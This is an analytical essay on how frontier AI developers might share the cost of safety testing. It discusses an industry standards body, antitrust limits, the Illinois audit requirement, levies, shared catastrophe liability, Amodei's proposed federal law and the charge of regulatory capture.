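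Alexander Tabarrok proposed in *The Private Provision of Public Goods via Dominant Assurance Contracts* (1998) that the organiser promise a small bonus to everyone who signs if the pledge fails. In the example with five signatures, a foundation could promise $1 million to each signatory. A developer would then gain $40 million by signing if the others signed and $1 million if they didn't, so signing would be better either way. If everybody signed, the foundation would pay nothing.

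Google, OpenAI and Anthropic seem willing to start SAFA without Meta, so Meta, unlike Russia, cannot block it. But Meta can then use any published standards without paying. Meta had more influence over the White House plan, which needed the president's support.

### Smaller and open-weight developers

Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepted that AI needs guardrails but asked who would write them and whose interests they would protect. 李 reports a similar worry that SAFA could become a barrier to entry, especially for open-weight developers.

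How much each developer pays depends heavily on the form of the fee. A start-up with revenue of $100 million would pay $80,000 at the example's rate of 0.08 percent. If the body instead charged $5 million for each model it tested, the start-up would pay 5 percent of its revenue per model, while the smaller of the two AI companies would pay about 0.01 percent. Open-weight developers may earn little from a very capable model, since other companies can download it and sell access to it. Under a fee based on revenue, they would then pay much less than it costs to test their models.

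Hassabis's proposal addresses part of the objection, because it exempts models below the frontier and gives open-source representatives seats on the board. But smaller developers face barriers besides money, since a large company can more easily withstand a 30-day wait and already has staff who deal with regulators. A developer that SAFA exempts now may later face standards it had no part in writing. Letting smaller developers vote on the standards before they have to pay would help, though the companies that do pay might object.

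### Control by those who pay

*The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, 2026) compares industry funding to the way banks used to pay agencies to rate their securities, which damaged public trust in ratings in the 2008 financial crisis. FINRA tries to avoid this problem by giving public representatives more board seats than the industry has, but critics still think it is too lenient. Kahn reports that in the first year after FINRA gained the power to label high-risk firms as "restricted", it labelled none, although SLCG Economic Consulting thought at least 13 deserved it. SLCG isn't neutral either, because it advises law firms on disputes with brokers.

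The Gujarat experiment suggests that pooled fees are still better than letting each developer hire its own tester. But the plants in that experiment didn't run the pool that paid their auditors. SAFA would assess its founders' models, and those founders would choose its first leaders.

A small membership makes this worse. FINRA can lose any one of its 3,000 firms without much effect on its budget. In the example with a fee on all revenue, the conglomerate supplies 80 percent of the money, so it would have the most influence over a voluntary body, because its threat to leave would be very serious.

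Nguyen and colleagues would keep industry money away from the people who define what "safe" means. Developers would instead pay for shared testing tools, and would commit money and access to their models together for several years so that they couldn't quietly withdraw one or the other. This seems sensible, because writing standards costs far less than running large tests, so a modest amount of neutral money would achieve a lot. But that money would have to come from governments or philanthropists, and the developers could once again wait for somebody else to pay.

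Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader*, accepts a narrow role for industry bodies but argues that they can't replace public oversight. SAFA's supporters could reply that no federal regulator was available in September 2026, so the alternative to SAFA was no common body. That is a good reason to start SAFA but a weaker one for leaving it permanently under its founders' control.

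### Antitrust law

Competitors that want to share costs must also consider antitrust law, which prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrict competition. Sharing the cost of a test suite is probably safe, but agreeing to release models later is much riskier because it resembles an agreement to sell less. Hassabis suggested that the standards body could coordinate a slowdown among frontier developers if the situation became serious enough.

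Companies have misused this sort of cooperation before. Makers of steel pipes for electrical wiring recruited new members for a standards association and paid for them to attend and vote against allowing plastic pipes in a safety code. In *Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* (1988), the US Supreme Court refused to shield the steel pipe makers from antitrust liability. The large American carmakers had agreed to share their research on pollution controls, and in 1969 the Justice Department sued them for allegedly using the agreement to delay those controls. They settled without admitting guilt. An agreement to share safety research can therefore slow that research if it assures each company that no rival will get ahead.

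Under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, companies that notify the government of a joint research project face ordinary damages instead of triple damages if they lose an antitrust case. Congress extended this protection to standards organisations in 2004, but only to those with open procedures and a balance of interests, and not to the companies that take part in them. A body that three developers ran for themselves might not qualify, so SAFA's founders have a reason to admit the smaller companies that fear the organisation.

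Legal caution could delay payment even if every developer wanted to pay immediately. If so, the money should arrive soon after the lawyers or the Justice Department approved the plan, without any change in rivals' behavior. So far the law doesn't seem to have delayed SAFA much. OpenAI's Chris Lehane saw no need for an exemption, and the planned launch is only about six months after Hassabis's essay. The law may matter more once SAFA has to decide what its members can agree on.

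FINRA is less exposed to antitrust suits because courts have given weight to the SEC's supervision of the securities industry. When the White House order stalled, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic lost the prospect of similar protection and their best chance of making Meta pay.

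## Laws that make developers pay

A law can make Meta pay whether or not it wants to join a standards body. But the law has to specify what the company pays for, and a duty to check its own models is much easier to write than a duty to fund research that helps its competitors.

### The Illinois audit

In July 2026 Illinois enacted SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. It mostly follows California's and New York's laws on disclosing safety practices, but Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that only Illinois requires an independent audit.

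The audit duty applies to "large frontier developers". The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* defines these as companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. Only a handful of models have passed that computing threshold, but analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. The law covers any developer whose models people in Illinois can use, even if the company is based in California or China.

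From 1 January 2028, each of these developers must hire an outside auditor every year. The developer chooses the auditor and may pay it, but the payment can't depend on the result, and neither may have a financial interest in the other. The auditor can see unredacted documents, though the developer may require it to read them on site and forbid copying.

The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the Act, for example by publishing a safety framework, following it and assessing its models for catastrophic risk. The audit mainly covers the company's procedures and doesn't necessarily include testing a model. The framework must also explain how the developer uses outsiders to assess catastrophic risk. That may lead to more outside testing, but it would still be of the developer's own models.

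Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It can remove trade secrets and anything that would endanger security, but must describe what kind of material it removed and why. Other developers may learn from the report, which has to explain the auditor's methods, but the most useful evidence may be missing, as with METR's assessment of Anthropic.

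Developers can't free ride on each other's audits, because OpenAI's audit doesn't fulfil Google's duty. Five developers therefore pay for five audits, and none of them has to pay for a test suite that all five could use. The auditors might build common tools themselves. An auditor that works for all five developers could recover the cost of a $10 million tool by charging each an extra $2 million. But it probably wouldn't share the tool with competing auditors, so only its own clients would benefit.

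As in Gujarat's usual system, the company chooses and pays its own auditor. The ban on paying for a good result should help, but an auditor that wants next year's contract still has a reason to be lenient. A non-profit that refuses developers' money, such as METR, could avoid this conflict by working for free, since the Act allows payment but doesn't require it. Philanthropists would then be paying for an audit that the law requires the company to get.

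### From a fee to a levy

From January 2027, Illinois will also require each large frontier developer to file a disclosure statement and pay its "pro rata share" of the state's costs of administering the Act. The Act doesn't define that share, so it could mean equal payments or payments in proportion to revenue.

This is close to a levy on the industry, although the money goes to administration rather than research. It does pay for a state agency to collect reports of serious safety incidents and, from 2029, combine them into an annual report for the legislature and the governor without naming the companies. If the report is detailed enough, developers can learn from each other's accidents. Fines under the Act, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, go into a fund that belongs to the Attorney General.

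A legislature could use the same method to pay for shared safety research. A levy of 0.1 percent on revenue would raise about $68 million a year from Anthropic alone, based on its revenue in the third quarter of 2026. That is nearly twice what all the backers of the Alignment Project contributed.

A small levy might not increase total funding, however, because it could replace voluntary gifts, as government money does in the earlier model of a grant pool. In that model, developer X alone gives $10 million, so a levy on X, Y and Z would pay for more research only if it raised more than $10 million. A smaller levy would only spread the cost across all three, which Y and Z would dislike.

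### Sharing the cost of a catastrophe

A law could give developers more to lose from each other's accidents, instead of telling them what to fund. Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, starts from the fact that a company can't pay more in damages than it has. Lawyers call a company "judgment-proof" when it owes more than it can pay. The coronavirus pandemic cost the US an estimated $16 trillion, far more than any AI developer could pay, and the victims of a comparable AI catastrophe would bear most of the loss themselves. A developer therefore has little financial reason to prevent damage beyond what it could pay for.

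Friedman, a law student at the University of Pennsylvania, proposes a system based on state insurance guaranty associations. When an American insurer becomes insolvent, the association in each state collects money from the other insurers and uses it to pay the failed company's policyholders, usually up to a limit. Similarly, if an AI developer caused a catastrophe and couldn't pay all the damages, the other frontier developers would have to cover the rest.

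Riskier developers would pay larger shares. Friedman suggests estimating risk from factors such as computing power, model size and AI revenue, much as the agency that insures American bank deposits uses a formula to set each bank's charges.

Suppose five identical developers can each pay up to $200 billion, and a catastrophe at any one of them would cause $600 billion of damage. Under ordinary liability, the responsible developer pays $200 billion and the victims bear the other $400 billion. Under shared liability, the other four developers cover that $400 billion by paying $100 billion each.

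Now suppose a $100 million test suite would lower the chance of a catastrophe at each developer by 0.075 percentage points. Under ordinary liability, the suite would save each developer $150 million on average. Under shared liability, it would save each developer another $75 million for each of its four rivals, for a total of $450 million. The table shows the mean wait in the symmetric war of attrition at a 10 percent discount rate, and what happens if the suite is only half as effective.

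| Reduction in each developer's risk | Value to each, ordinary liability | Mean wait | Value to each, shared liability | Mean wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.075 points | $150m | 16 years | $450m | 2.3 years |
| 0.0375 points | $75m | Nobody ever pays | $225m | 6.4 years |

Shared liability shortens the wait because it makes every year without the suite more expensive for each developer. In the second row, it also turns five stubborn types into possible providers.

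Shared liability doesn't remove free riding, since a developer still saves $100 million if a rival buys the suite. In the first row, the five developers lose $400 million to delay under either rule, because shared liability shortens the wait but makes each year of it more expensive. The public gains more clearly, because the suite arrives almost 14 years earlier.

In *Turning Rivals into Watchdogs*, Friedman expects developers to respond by making agreements, which could avoid the war of attrition altogether. Friedman argues that if every developer is liable for the others' accidents, every firm benefits from sharing alignment tools. Developers might also insure each other, as many large American law firms do, and charge less to members with better safety practices. Friedman thinks antitrust law would probably allow genuine safety agreements, but suggests the statute could include an explicit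 exemption.

Developers would also have a reason to watch each other for carelessness, but this monitoring is a public good too. If OpenAI spends $10 million finding a dangerous flaw in one of xAI's models, Google, Meta and Anthropic are protected from liability as much as OpenAI is, so each may prefer to leave the work to OpenAI. OpenAI would also need xAI's permission to examine the model.

One objection is that a developer might take more risks if its rivals will pay for part of the damage, a problem economists call moral hazard. Friedman's simplest answer is that the rivals pay only after the responsible developer has used up everything it has, so it has as much to lose as under ordinary liability. Friedman notes that this could destroy a company close to an important safety breakthrough, so a law might set a lower threshold and treat the rivals' payments as a loan. Friedman also argues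 that moral hazard already exists, with the public bearing the cost, and that rivals are in a better position than the public to object.

The formula for dividing the bill seems a more serious problem. Friedman wants it to reward developers for becoming safer, but computing power, model size and revenue mostly measure how big a developer is. A company that doubled its spending on safety would owe the same amount. Regulators would need to measure how careful each developer is, and they could only do that through the kind of independent testing that is already short of money.

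Sharing also helps less with the largest catastrophes. Five developers with $200 billion each could pay $1 trillion, leaving $15 trillion of a $16 trillion disaster uncovered. None of this works unless courts hold the responsible developer liable, as Friedman acknowledges. Developers who think they would usually win in court have little reason to fear a share of another developer's bill.

### Amodei's plan

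Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, disagrees with Friedman about who should be liable. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that AI companies should be responsible for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, with responsibility "apportioned based on fault". Under shared liability, a careful developer could owe billions for another company's mistake. Amodei also thinks liability isn't enough without regulation.

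The quotation comes from *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), an essay of 30 November 2026. It outlines a federal law with five parts: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside companies, a limit on using AI to improve AI, and government power over the pace of development. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) quotes the main provisions. Government agencies or third parties they license would have to test frontier models, and every frontier developer would have to give embedded evaluators roughly the same access as employees. Developers would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger new model to build the next one.

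These provisions specify who must be tested but not who pays the testers. Taxpayers would presumably pay for testing by a government agency unless the agency charged fees, while a licensed company would probably bill the developer.

Anthropic's earlier proposals are more specific. Its *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June, would require each frontier developer to engage at least one independent evaluator. A draft bill that Anthropic later showed to members of Congress would let developers pay their evaluators as long as the payment didn't depend on the results, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). This is essentially the Illinois rule. Anthropic's head of federal affairs said the draft translated the June proposals into legislative language, in a statement quoted in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Does Not Understand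 Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (2026).

The June proposals also include something closer to a public good, Anthropic's call for "governments and industry" to set standards for evaluators and make sure they have enough money. Anthropic's summary doesn't specify how the two would split the bill, so each could wait for the other to pay. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found a similar gap in OpenAI's plan, which details how federal law would override state law but leaves policymakers to build most of the institutions that would assess developers.

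Anthropic expects to spend at least $200 million a year on Accenture's evaluators. If a law led five developers to spend that much each, they would pay $1 billion a year for evaluators who each work inside one company. That is about 2,000 times the annual funding needed for the Inspect Evals library, which any developer can use.

Amodei's essay also describes a reason for developers to fund shared research even if no law requires it. Amodei tells new employees who chose Anthropic because of a particular safety practice to mention this to the companies they turned down. Amodei says that after a few have done so, the other companies nearly always become much more interested in the practice. If that is right, safety work helps a developer recruit, and rivals copy it to compete for the same people. This may explain why several developers have safety teams and publish research. Recruiting gives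 them less reason to pay for maintenance or a common fund, because few applicants have heard of either.

Amodei nevertheless concludes that voluntary action isn't enough, writing that "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law" (quoted in VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*). Congress had passed no such law in the eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay on the subject. Democrats will control both houses from January 2027. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, thinks this could revive legislation, though President Trump may resist it. Amodei wants any federal law to leave states free to go further in most areas, so the Illinois audit could survive. Illinois would also let a developer meet its requirements by complying with an equally strict federal law, which would spare the developer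 a second audit.

### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called Amodei's plan obvious "regulatory capture", meaning large companies would get rules that protect them from competition. Sacks argued that testing and evaluation are fixed costs that a big developer with one family of models can absorb, but that they don't suit the many small custom models businesses are starting to use.

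This is partly right, because a fixed cost takes a much larger share of a start-up's revenue than of Anthropic's. Start-ups and open-source developers would also find it much harder to get a model certified, as Axios' *Behind the Curtain* points out.

One reply is that the rules exempt small companies. The Illinois audit doesn't apply to companies with less than $500 million in revenue. Anthropic's June proposals would cover only companies that earn more than $500 million from AI or spend more than $1 billion on AI research and development, and only their models above a certain size. Most start-ups are far below these limits. But the Illinois computing-power threshold counts the training of the original model as well as any later fine-tuning. So it isn't entirely clear whether the audit would apply to a bank with $500 million in revenue that customised somebody else's very large model, which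 is close to the case that worries Sacks.

Safety advocates instead reply that small models can be dangerous too, especially if people can download them and remove their safeguards. This may be true, but it weakens the first reply. If small models are dangerous, exempting them leaves a gap in the law, and closing that gap imposes the costs Sacks describes on their developers.

Before Sacks made the accusation, Amodei (2026) had written in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that Anthropic had supported regulation even when this led people to accuse it of regulatory capture. Some of Anthropic's critics think it has asked for too little. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that the draft bill reads as though the company's business interests had won, and that it is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a rival bill in Congress. Hashim and Sacks could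 both be right, since a rule can be too weak to stop a dangerous model and still be expensive for a small company.

Shared tools would answer part of Sacks's objection. Testing has a high fixed cost mainly because each company must build or buy its own tests, and a start-up that could use a free, well-maintained suite would spend much less. A large developer that wanted regulation to hold back small competitors would have a reason not to fund such a suite. If Anthropic paid for one that every start-up could use to comply with the law, Sacks's charge would be harder to believe.
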